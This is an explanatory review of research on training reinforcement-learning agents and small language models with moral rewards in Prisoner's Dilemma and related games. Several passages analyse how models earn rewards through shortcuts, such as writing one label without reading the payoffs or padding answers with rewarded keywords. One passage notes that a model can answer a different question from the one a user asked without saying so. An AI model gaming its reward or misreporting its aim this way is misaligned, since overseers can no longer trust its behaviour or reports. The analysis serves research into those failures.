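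This training succeeded by its own measure, since the agents rarely broke their norm. But the norm covered only their own betrayals and not how their choice of partner affected the group, so a designer who looked only at the moral reward would have missed the problem.

In most populations, selfish agents ended up defecting nearly all the time, despite the presence of moral agents. Even among utilitarians, their cooperation fell to about 10%. They cooperated most, at close to 40%, where equality agents were the majority. Equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40% of the time, so selfish agents did not cooperate most when surrounded by the most cooperative agents.

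### Guilt, envy and influence

In the matrix games above, an agent cooperates by choosing the move called "cooperate". *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used small video games in which agents had to learn which behaviour was cooperative. Five agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never grows back if the agents strip it bare. Agents can also fire a beam that takes points from another agent.

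Ordinary learners did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then gave agents a dislike of unequal results, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain human behaviour:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

Agent $i$ has $r_i$ points, and there are $N$ agents. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much an agent's reward falls when others have more (roughly envy), and $\beta$ sets how much it falls when others have less (roughly guilt). The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If one agent has 10 apples and the other four have 6 each, the leader is 4 ahead of everyone, so guilt subtracts 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and leaves a reward of 9.8. Each of the others is 4 behind one of its four peers, so envy subtracts 5 × 4 / 4 = 5 and leaves a reward of 1.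 Because apples arrive at different moments, the agents in the experiment compared running totals in which older apples counted for less.

When all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned up the waste, and the group collected far more apples. Guilt had to be nearly universal to work, because free-riders could take advantage of a guilty minority. Envy did not help in Cleanup but helped a great deal in Harvest, where a single envious agent could police the other four by fining those who took too much. However, the fines used up much of what the group had gained.

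The rewards also helped for a reason unrelated to fairness. A selfish agent in these games has trouble connecting a greedy act with a shortage that arrives much later. Guilt and envy respond almost at once, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed them. The moral reward may therefore teach restraint by giving the agent an early signal about its own long-term interests, whether or not the agent learns any concern for equality.

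These agents could see one another's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Researchers are still working on this limitation and others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) concerns cooperation among agents that cannot observe others' rewards, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) concerns games in which players have unequal positions.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by rewarding agents for affecting what others did. The agent compares how another agent is likely to act, given what it has just done, with how the other would act on average across all the things it might have done instead. The influence reward for agent $k$ adds up these differences over the other agents:

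$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $a$ is an agent's action, and $s_j$ is the situation as agent $j$ sees it. If another agent would normally be equally likely to go left or right, but goes left with 90% probability after seeing your move, you earn a reward of about 0.37. If it would have acted the same way whatever you did, you earn nothing.

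In one run of Cleanup, an agent trained this way learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour with a limited field of view learned that movement meant apples, and changed course in response. Groups with influence rewards beat the previous best scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. When the agents could also send messages, those most influenced by messages tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest), which suggests that the messages were informative.

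This formula has no moral content, since a threat can change someone's behaviour as much as a helpful signal can. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that honest messages may depend on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly, because others would stop listening to a liar. The agents were rewarded for influence rather than good conduct, but learned to behave well in an environment where being useful was a good way to influence others.

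### Learning from sanctions

The agents described so far got their moral rewards directly from a designer. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learned what to avoid from one another's punishments. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten so many other berries that it couldn't tell which one had poisoned it.

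Some groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, though it couldn't see the mark itself. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. The shooter lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked. Other groups had this taboo and a "silly rule", which was an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

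The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and groups with a taboo earned higher rewards than groups without one, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The silly rule raised group rewards further for a time. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found significantly higher group rewards with the silly rule in three of them, all in the middle of training. Two of those differences remained significant after a correction for the ten comparisons.

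Their explanation is that agents can reuse what they learn from enforcing one rule to enforce another, but must learn to comply with each rule separately. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the offence, so more offences mean more practice. Avoiding a taboo berry requires learning its particular colour, which is easier when punishment is quick and reliable. The timing supports this, since punishment rose before agents began eating fewer taboo berries. Groups that punished more early on also spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79 under one taboo. Under two taboos the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could be due to chance.

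The researchers also placed each agent alone in a room with a single berry. Agents trained with taboos still avoided the forbidden colours, including the harmless one, though nobody was there to punish them. This meets the definition of internalisation, but the agents couldn't discover that the harmless berry was now safe to eat, because learning was switched off and each trial lasted at most 30 steps. An agent with a fixed aversion to a colour would behave the same way in this test as one that respected a rule.

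In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the rules emerge, whereas the designers of the previous simulation had chosen the taboos and made it profitable to enforce them. Every agent received a public record of each opportunity one agent had to punish another by zapping it, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and received an intrinsic reward for punishing in line with the group's verdicts. Sanctions are more practical to share than rewards. For example, a human driver can honk at a self-driving car but can't broadcast how satisfied they are with each moment of a journey.

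If a few agents happened to punish the same behaviour early in training, the classifiers learned the pattern, more agents joined in, and punishing that behaviour became a norm. In two group games, this reduced free-riding, led the agents to cooperate in the same way and raised their average reward. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a group may settle on a worse norm than another it could have had. The agents' built-in motive to side with the group did not depend on whether the group's norm did any good.

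### From simple learners to language models

These simulations show that either a reward or sanctions from other agents can produce a stable pattern of behavior in an agent that began with none. They give no comparable evidence about agents that already have human language and a moral vocabulary. The berry-eating agents began with random weights and needed hundreds of millions of steps to learn what a language model could learn from a one-sentence warning. A language model has also been trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, food taboos and what people think of traitors, so it may cooperate before it has received any reward.

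The effect of a moral reward is harder to isolate in a language model than in a simple learning agent. If an agent that learns only a table of eight numbers comes to favour cooperation, the preference must have come from training. Tennant and colleagues later applied the same reward design to a language model, where training could also have strengthened habits the model had already picked up from human writing.

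## Fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (ICLR 2025), Tennant and colleagues applied moral rewards to a language model. They wanted to know whether rewards defined by a short formula could change how the model treats a partner, and whether the change would carry over to games it had not trained on.

### The prompt and the training

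Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google that could already follow instructions. It has about two billion weights, which is very small for a language model. They chose it because many agents in practical use will have to be small enough to run on individual devices.

Each prompt gave the previous round and a small table of payoffs, then asked which action the model would take "in order to achieve the highest possible score in points" and told it not to explain its reasoning. In the main experiments, action1 meant cooperating and action2 meant defecting, but the prompt contained neither word and didn't mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model might then have recited something it had read about the game. The researchers also tried letters, digits and random strings as labels, but kept action1 and action2 because they gave the most stable training.

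The agent sees one previous round and nothing earlier, so it can face only four histories, as the table-based agents of 2023 did.

A training run lasted 1,000 episodes, each starting from a randomly chosen previous round. In each episode the model played five rounds against tit-for-tat, or three against a second language model that was also learning, and then the program updated the weights. A run against tit-for-tat gave the model about 5,000 moves to learn from. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and averaged the results. They excluded about one in six of the early runs because the model never produced a permitted answer.

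The updates used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models. PPO compares the reward for an answer with the reward it expected in that situation, makes better-than-expected answers more likely, and limits how far a single update can move the model. A further penalty keeps the model close to the original. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the software library used in the study, describes a reward built from a score for each answer and this penalty. In simplified form:

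$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $R$ is the score, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability the model now gives to its answer, and $p_{\text{original}}$ is the probability the original model would have given it. The weight $\beta$ started at 0.2. If training has raised the probability of "action1" from 10% to 90%, the logarithm is about 2.2 and the penalty about 0.44. The program also rescaled the scores and adjusted $\beta$ during training, so the penalty isn't in the same units as the game's points.

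### The four rewards

The game reward is the agent's own points. The deontological reward is −3 if the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. A fourth reward combines the agent's own points with the deontological penalty. Under all four rewards, any answer other than the two permitted ones scores −6.

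If the partner cooperated last time, the rewards for the present round are as follows:

| Agent now | Partner now | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

Suppose the agent defects and the partner cooperates again. The agent gets 4 points and the partner none, so the game reward is 4 and the utilitarian reward is 4 + 0 = 4. The deontological reward is −3, and the combined reward is 4 − 3 = 1. If both cooperate, the game reward is 3, the utilitarian reward is 6, the deontological reward is 0 and the combined reward is 3. Only the game reward is higher when the agent defects than when both cooperate.

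If the partner defected last time, the penalty does not apply, so the deontological reward is 0 whatever the agent does and the combined reward equals the game reward.

In a single round, the game reward always favours defecting and the utilitarian reward always favours cooperating, whatever the partner did before. Under the combined reward, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting if the partner last cooperated, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating if the partner last defected. The best reply is therefore to copy the partner's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. It results from combining a selfish aim with one prohibition, without any explicit term for retaliation.

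### What the agents learned

With the game reward, the model learned to defect nearly all the time. When the researchers repeated the training with the labels reversed, so that action2 meant cooperating, the model cooperated slightly more at first but still ended up nearly always defecting.

Constant defection is an odd strategy to learn from playing tit-for-tat, because constant cooperation earns far more over ten rounds. Constant defection is better only for a player who values each round less than a third as much as the one before. Tennant and colleagues had hoped that tit-for-tat would be a good "teacher" of reciprocity. The training method probably explains why it wasn't. Each answer gets its own score, and the partner retaliates only in the next round, after the program has scored the defection. The retaliation lowers the score of the next answer, whatever that answer is, so the model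 can't learn from it that the earlier defection was a mistake.

Counting rewards from later rounds doesn't necessarily sustain cooperation, though. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on their own payoffs, including those from later rounds. The models were inclined to cooperate at first but still drifted into greedy play. Both players were learning, so neither could rely on a fixed partner to return a favour.

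The same researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a training algorithm that takes the partner's gains into account. The algorithm strengthens moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done well, and weakens them when it has done badly. Models trained this way learned to cooperate and to punish greedy partners while still pursuing their own payoffs. So a language model can learn to cooperate without any moral reward, as the selfish table-based agents sometimes did in easier games.

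In the study by Tennant and colleagues, the deontological agent quickly learned not to defect against a cooperator, and avoided doing so nearly 100% of the time. During training it also came to prefer cooperation in general, even with partners who had just defected, although its reward did not favor this. A possible explanation, other than generosity, is that the prompts for the different histories are almost identical, so an update that makes "action1" more likely after one will tend to make it more likely after the others.

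The utilitarian agent also reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, but more slowly. The agent with the combined reward cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against cooperators. Two tit-for-tat players starting from random moves would behave in roughly the same way. They would keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, keep defecting after mutual defection, and alternate after a mixed round. When two language models learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

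What a model learns from a reward also depends on the starting model. moralgym, which publishes fine-tuned models, reports that a similar combined reward produced strict reciprocity in Gemma but almost unconditional cooperation in a larger model, Mistral-7B. Mistral's version earned fewer points than it could have, because the best reply to a defector in this game is to copy it.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

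In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the game reward for the first 500 episodes and on a moral reward for the remaining 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the agent changes its priorities rather than losing knowledge.

Cooperation rose after the switch to the moral reward, but by the end of training it had not reached the level of agents trained on that reward throughout. This may be because the retrained agents had only half as much moral training. In later tests they played much like the others, though they fell somewhat further short of the moral standards.

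Traces of the earlier training also remained. In one test, the researchers gave the agents a prompt that mentioned a game and the partner's last action but no payoffs. The agent retrained on the deontological reward still copied defection more often than chance, as did the agent trained only on the game, whereas the agent trained only on the deontological reward tended to copy cooperation.

Moral fine-tuning might let a developer repair a model that has already picked up bad behaviour, provided, as Tennant and colleagues point out, that the developer has access to its weights. But the result also shows how easily 500 episodes can change a strategy. The researchers did not try the reverse order, a moral reward followed by the game reward, which would matter to anyone worried that later training can easily remove moral training. Selfishness was trained away so quickly that it would be surprising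 if morality learned in the same way lasted much longer.

### Four unfamiliar games

To test for transfer, the researchers had each trained agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games in the same format. They changed the labels to action3 for cooperating and action4 for defecting. The partner now moved at random so that the agent would meet every kind of history.

The experiments measured moral regret, which is the largest moral reward available in the game minus the moral reward the agent received, so zero is the best possible result. On the deontological measure, an agent has no regret if it never defects against an opponent who previously cooperated. On the utilitarian measure, regret depends on the players' total payoff. In Defective Coordination, for example, the players get 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. The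 largest total is 8, so a round of mutual cooperation, with a total of 2, has a regret of 6.

The next table gives the total points for each result. The last two columns, calculated from the payoffs, give the average regret of two very simple agents against a random partner, as a share of the largest total.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Regret if agent always cooperates | Regret if agent always defects |
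|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 50% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% | 69% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

The utilitarian agent had less utilitarian regret than the others in most of the games. It did better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in the three coordination games (Stag Hunt, Bach or Stravinsky and Defective Coordination), especially Defective Coordination. An agent that always cooperates has the same pattern of regret, and the utilitarian agent's recorded moves show that it almost always cooperated, regardless of the payoffs or its partner's previous move.

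In Defective Coordination, defecting against a random partner produces an average total of 4 for the two players, compared with 1 for cooperating. The payoffs were in the prompt, so an agent that had learned to raise the players' total would have defected. The agent kept cooperating, which is good evidence that it had learned a habit. Tennant and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that because mutual cooperation always produces the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, training on it biased the agent towards cooperation regardless of the goal behind the reward.

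Still, the evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from one game. Against a random partner, cooperating gives the higher average total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, and in Bach or Stravinsky the two moves are equally good. An agent that really cared about the total could therefore have cooperated in all four. The model may also be too small to compare the totals in a table, in which case its failure could reflect its arithmetic as much as its values. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent may also have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account.

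The deontological agent had very little deontological regret in any of the games, and the researchers conclude that the norm transferred better than the utilitarian policy. The comparison favors the norm in one respect, because an agent that always cooperates can't break a rule against betraying cooperators. The utilitarian agent did just as well on the deontological measure without having trained on it.

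The deontological agent also behaved differently in these tests. In training it had come to cooperate even with defectors, but now it mostly defected after its partner had defected. Both responses comply with the norm, and the reward did not favour either, so it did not determine how the agent would treat defectors. In the tests, the agent came close to copying its partner's last action, which satisfies the norm in every game and is easy because the prompt includes that action.

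The difficulty is clearest in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Their combined payoff is the same at either concert, and nothing in the payoffs makes one choice kinder than the other. "Cooperate" and "defect" are just the researchers' names for the two actions. An agent could get a perfect deontological score in this game without recognising a betrayal, because the game contains nothing that most people would call one.

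### Labels, positions and payoffs

In a more revealing test, the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant cooperating and action1 meant defecting, and changed the payoff table to match. An agent that used the table to find the cooperative move should have switched labels. Instead, the game-trained agent kept choosing action2, which made it appear very moral, while the agents trained on moral rewards appeared less moral than before.

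Tennant and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned the meaning of the two labels so firmly that it couldn't reason about them in reverse. A simpler description is that training had made the model more likely to output one label and less likely to output the other. The prompt stated the new payoffs, so an agent that understood action1 as "the move that helps us both" should have noticed that action1 no longer did.

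The tests with action3 and action4 do not rule this out. The agents had not trained on those labels and still behaved much as they had in training, but the researchers kept the lower number for cooperating in all the tests with new labels. A habit of choosing the lower number would therefore have produced the same cooperation. A further test could make action4 the cooperative move or use names with no natural order.

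Reordering only the rows or only the columns of the table made little difference, so the agents weren't simply choosing whatever stood in a certain row. But when the researchers reversed both, the game-trained agent chose the cooperative action as often as it had previously chosen defection, and looked more cooperative than the agents trained on moral rewards. The payoffs were the same, so the new order might slow a person down but shouldn't make a selfish player cooperative.

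When the researchers reworded the game to give the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the agents' choices hardly changed, which suggests that the training hadn't tied their behaviour to one format. They then replaced the numbers with a story about two flatmates, who can each clean the flat or wait for the other to do it. In another version, they named the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the model to recall the payoffs. In both cases the choices moved closer to chance, although agents trained on either moral reward still leaned towards cooperation and the game-trained agent towards defection. Some of the training therefore carried over to an everyday situation, but much less than to another set of numbers.

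Finally, Tennant and colleagues removed the payoffs and the story. Told only that they were playing a game and had to choose action3 or action4, most of the fine-tuned models chose the same label over 80% of the time, and the deontological agent strongly favoured action3. The researchers consider two explanations: the moral strategy may have spread to games in general, or the model may have learned to pick the first label in numerical order. The second seems more likely, because without payoffs neither action helps or harms anyone, so there is no moral choice to make. The game-trained agent tended to choose action4 after its partner had chosen action3. The researchers take this as a warning that selfish motives learned in one setting can lead to selfish behaviour elsewhere, but the agent's choice isn't selfish either, since it has no consequences.

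### Asking for points and rewarding something else

The model was always prompted to choose the action that would bring the highest score, whichever reward it was training on. For the agent trained on the game reward, this instruction matched the reward, at least for a single round. It may therefore have defected because it was following the prompt as much as because it was selfish.

For the utilitarian agent, the moral reward conflicted with the prompt's request to maximise points. Defecting earns the agent one more point than cooperating in any one round, but training rewarded it for cooperating. This could be encouraging, since it means that a moral reward can override an explicit request to maximise points. But the model could also have learned to ignore both the request and the payoff table. The payoffs never changed during the main training runs, so the model never had to read them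 to earn a reward. It could earn the full utilitarian reward by writing "action1" every time, and avoid the deontological penalty by checking at most one word in the prompt, the partner's last move.

A further practical worry is that a user who asks a model with this training which move scores highest would get the answer to a different question without being told. A prompt that gave the same payoffs but asked what the agent would do, without mentioning a high score, would have avoided the conflict. The flatmate story left out both the request for points and the numbers, so it can't show how much the wording mattered.

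To test whether training achieves more than an instruction, Tennant and colleagues also prompted the original model to act as a deontological or a utilitarian person. The comparison failed because the original model rarely gave a permitted answer to the structured prompt, with or without the moral instruction. Fine-tuning partly taught the model to give permitted answers. The study therefore shows that the different rewards led to different behaviour, but not that any of them worked better than a moral instruction in the prompt.

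### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Tennant and colleagues say that their method needs a reward designed for a particular environment, while human feedback can cover anything people can write about. To compute the utilitarian reward, the training program must know or reliably estimate what both players received. The deontological reward needs only a record of the partner's last move, so it is easier to use when other people's payoffs are hidden. Outside a game, though, someone would have to decide which actions count as cooperation.

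Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, add that intrinsic rewards are simple and can't adapt to users with different values. They propose combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences. The intrinsic rewards would provide a fixed, visible base of values, and the learned part would adapt to individual users. However, the learned part would bring back some of the opacity that moral rewards were meant to avoid, and the two parts could conflict.

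In a conference talk, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also recommended training on a wider range of prompts and games to improve transfer and robustness. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop version of the study, proposes training across many environments as the next step. The choice of game may matter too. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that moral training carried over to unrelated settings when the model had played public goods games, but not when it had played two-player reciprocity games.

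## Whether trained moral behaviour carries over to new situations

The Gemma agents of Tennant and colleagues kept some of their trained behaviour in other two-player games, though a habit of writing one label could explain much of this. Later researchers varied the training more and tested models in situations less like it. A model can pass a test that resembles its training without having learned anything general. In less similar tests, the model may have behaved well even before this training, so researchers need to compare it with the original model to see what the training added.

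### A formula based on Kant

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o without any reward. They calculated the best choice for an agent with given preferences, wrote out the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it. One version of the model learned from the choices of a purely self-interested agent. The other learned from *Homo moralis*, an agent that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described in 2013. It cares partly about its own payoff and partly about what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea that comes from Kant:

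$$U(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's strategy, $\hat{y}$ is the strategy it expects from the other player, and $\pi$ is the agent's own average points. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the Kantian part counts, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

The training game is a sequential version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The agent is equally likely to have either role, so it needs a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 points and mutual defection gives each 38. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. The agent's estimates of how often the other player cooperates come from an experiment with people. They are 33% for first moves, 28% for replies to cooperation and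 11% for replies to defection.

Suppose the agent cooperates when it moves first and copies the other player when it moves second. Moving first earns it 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points on average, and moving second earns 0.33 × 81 + 0.67 × 38 = 52.2, which makes 49.7 overall. If both players used this strategy, they would always cooperate and get 81 each. Half of 49.7 plus half of 81 is 65.3. The same calculation for three other strategies gives:

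| Strategy | Points against people | Points if both use it | *Homo moralis* utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, defect second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, copy when second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Always cooperate | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

A self-interested agent playing against people considers only its own points, so it cooperates when it moves first, hoping for cooperation in return, and defects when it moves second. *Homo moralis* copies the other player's move.

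Each version of GPT-4o trained on 400 examples with different payoffs. For 320 of them, the researchers chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different strategy. GPT-4o had to use the numbers to reproduce the answers, whereas the Gemma agents could earn their rewards without reading the payoff table.

Results on one set of test payoffs are good evidence that the trained moral behaviour carried over. Mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the cooperator 10. Exploitation thus earned the pair 100 points and cooperation 90, and since each player was equally likely to end up on either side, exploitation scored higher on the Kantian part of the formula. With these payoffs, the moral model cooperated in reply to cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 100% for the other five sets. A variant trained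 without cues about the agent's identity always defected first, defected in reply to cooperation and cooperated in reply to defection. A habit of being nice could not have produced this strategy, which is the formula's best under the beliefs used in training, by 39.91 to 39.89.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on self-interested choices also stopped it from returning cooperation, which an instruction to be purely self-interested didn't do. Before fine-tuning, the model returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. That rose to 100% when the researchers gave it the instruction in the prompt, and fell to zero after fine-tuning.

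### From one game to others

Lu and colleagues then tested the models on two games they had not trained on. In the trust game, the first player can invest money with the second, who can return a share or keep everything. A self-interested second player keeps everything, but the self-interested model returned money in 55% of runs. In the variant without identity cues, the figure was only 9%. The cues made a large difference to whether self-interest carried over to this game, although Lu and colleagues describe their effect as limited.

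The moral model shows a similar contrast. In two of the six trust games, the Kantian formula also favours keeping the money, because returning it does not increase the pair's total earnings. In those two games, the variant without identity cues kept the money in 92% of runs, compared with 35% for the main version.

The models did worse in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of 100 points and both get 10 if the other rejects it. Under both formulas, a player should accept an offer of 15, since it is more than 10. The self-interested model never accepted that offer, and the moral model accepted it 2% of the time. People accepted it 81% of the time. GPT-4o had accepted it in 54% of runs before training, so training moved both models away from the preferences they were supposed to acquire.

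A habit left over from training may be part of the reason. In every training example for the self-interested agent, the right answer for the second mover was 0, which meant "don't cooperate". In the ultimatum game, 0 meant "reject". But the model accepted nearly all the more even splits, so it wasn't just repeating a digit.

### Cars and prices

The next tests left the standard games behind. Lu and colleagues asked the models about self-driving cars that must either kill their passengers or hit a larger number of pedestrians. Both trained versions always said that the moral choice was to sacrifice the passenger, but so did ordinary GPT-4o. The models differed more when asked to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy each kind of car:

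| Car and companion | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested model | Moral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues take the moral model's steady answers as a sign that it treats everyone alike, as a Kantian would. However, GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers about the life-saving car before any moral training. The self-interested model's answers did change, but oddly, it expressed almost no interest in buying the car that protects passengers, which a selfish passenger should want.

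In the pricing test, two copies of a model ran competing firms for 300 rounds. If each firm maximised its own profit and took the other's price as given, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. The researchers gave the models one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that pointed out the gains from undercutting a rival.

| Model | Average price, long-run profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
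|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral model's prices were the best for shoppers, and Lu and colleagues consider its below-competitive price consistent with Kantian preferences. But the Kantian part of the formula pushes prices up, because the formula counts only the firm's own profit, and if both firms always charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price. With the study's demand equation and equal weights, two *Homo moralis* firms would settle at a price of about 1.71. In training, the model may have learned a looser idea of fairness that includes customers. With only three runs for each pairing and prompt, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

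Fine-tuning on 400 worked examples of a game also changed GPT-4o's results on standard safety tests. Its score for resisting attempts to extract forbidden content rose from 0.22 to 0.84, while its factual accuracy hardly changed. But Lu and colleagues give only one score per test for "the fine-tuned model" and don't compare the moral version with the self-interested one, so the gain may have come from something other than morality, such as practice at careful step-by-step answers.

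### Rewarding the reasons

If an agent can make the right move out of habit, an obvious remedy is to reward its reasons too. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) started from 680 written dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and the agent must kill him or refuse to. For every dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned from utilitarianism, duty and virtue, and picked the action each theory favours. In the soldier's case, utilitarianism favoured killing him and the other two favoured refusing.

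The three theories disagreed in only 171 of the 680 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 50 to test it. They trained a separate copy for each theory. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action the theory favoured, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2.

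On the 50 unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The duty score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then fell. The virtue score began at 0.586 and never improved, perhaps because the model already leaned that way.

An and Du calculate these scores by converting the model's agreement with each theory into three numbers that add up to 1. Their formula magnifies differences, so the scores are not shares of correct decisions. With a scaling constant of 0.1, for instance, a model that agreed with utilitarianism in 80% of cases and with each of the other theories in 45% would get a utilitarian score of 0.94. The reported scores are also the best that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. This does not affect the utilitarian result, which peaked at the last step, but it makes the duty result look better.

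The order of the options may also have affected the results. An and Du report that utilitarianism favoured the second action in 41.3% of dilemmas, duty in 25.1% and virtue in 28.2%. A model that always chose the second action would agree with utilitarianism most often, even if it ignored consequences. Shuffling the options would show whether the model was choosing by position.

An and Du call their 50 test dilemmas "out-of-distribution" only in the sense that they were not used in training. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, in the same format and with labels from the same model. The study therefore has much the same weakness that An and Du objected to in the work of Tennant and colleagues, whose test games they considered too similar to the training games.

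The reward for reasoning is based on the use of keywords. As An and Du argue, it can't make up for a bad decision, because the wrong action with the maximum for keywords earns 1 point, while the right action with none earns 3. But their training algorithm compares four answers to the same dilemma and strengthens those that score above the group's average. When all four choose the same action, they earn the same points for the decision, so only their use of keywords affects which answers are strengthened. A model could therefore learn to write "greatest good" more often without becoming any more likely to act on it.

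Ordinary training on human feedback may have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the possibility that models' moral explanations are "rhetoric without substance". A coding model that had received less moral feedback used fewer moral words and scored lower on a scale of moral development than models with comparable underlying abilities. The researchers acknowledge that this argument may be circular, because the top of the scale closely resembles what feedback training aims for. If *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) is right, rewarding models for moral arguments that they grade themselves is no safer, because it makes them "decisive but pliable".

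A better test of reasoning would change one fact that the stated reasons depend on. If a model's stated reason for killing the soldier is to save ten lives, its decision should change when the soldier threatens nobody. If the decision stays the same, the stated reason did not produce it.

### From numbers to text worlds

*Pedagogical Games* tested the largest change between training and test situations. Researchers trained a model on multi-agent games made up entirely of numbers, with no moral language, then placed it in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. The moral training cut harmful actions there by up to 35%, so about two-thirds remained even in the best case. Still, a habit of writing "action1" is unlikely to explain the reduction, because the new environments didn't use that label.

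The effect appeared only after repeated public goods games, not after two-player games of reciprocity. This may be because an agent can do well in a reciprocity game by copying its partner's last move, but most other situations have no such move to copy. In a public goods game, giving benefits a whole group, so a policy learned there may have more to do with other people's welfare. But group games also tend to offer more choices and more varied histories, and that variety might help regardless of the games' moral content. Training on a group game with only two options would help separate the two explanations.

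The difficulty of the environment also had to match the model's ability. This makes failures harder to interpret, including Gemma's in Defective Coordination.

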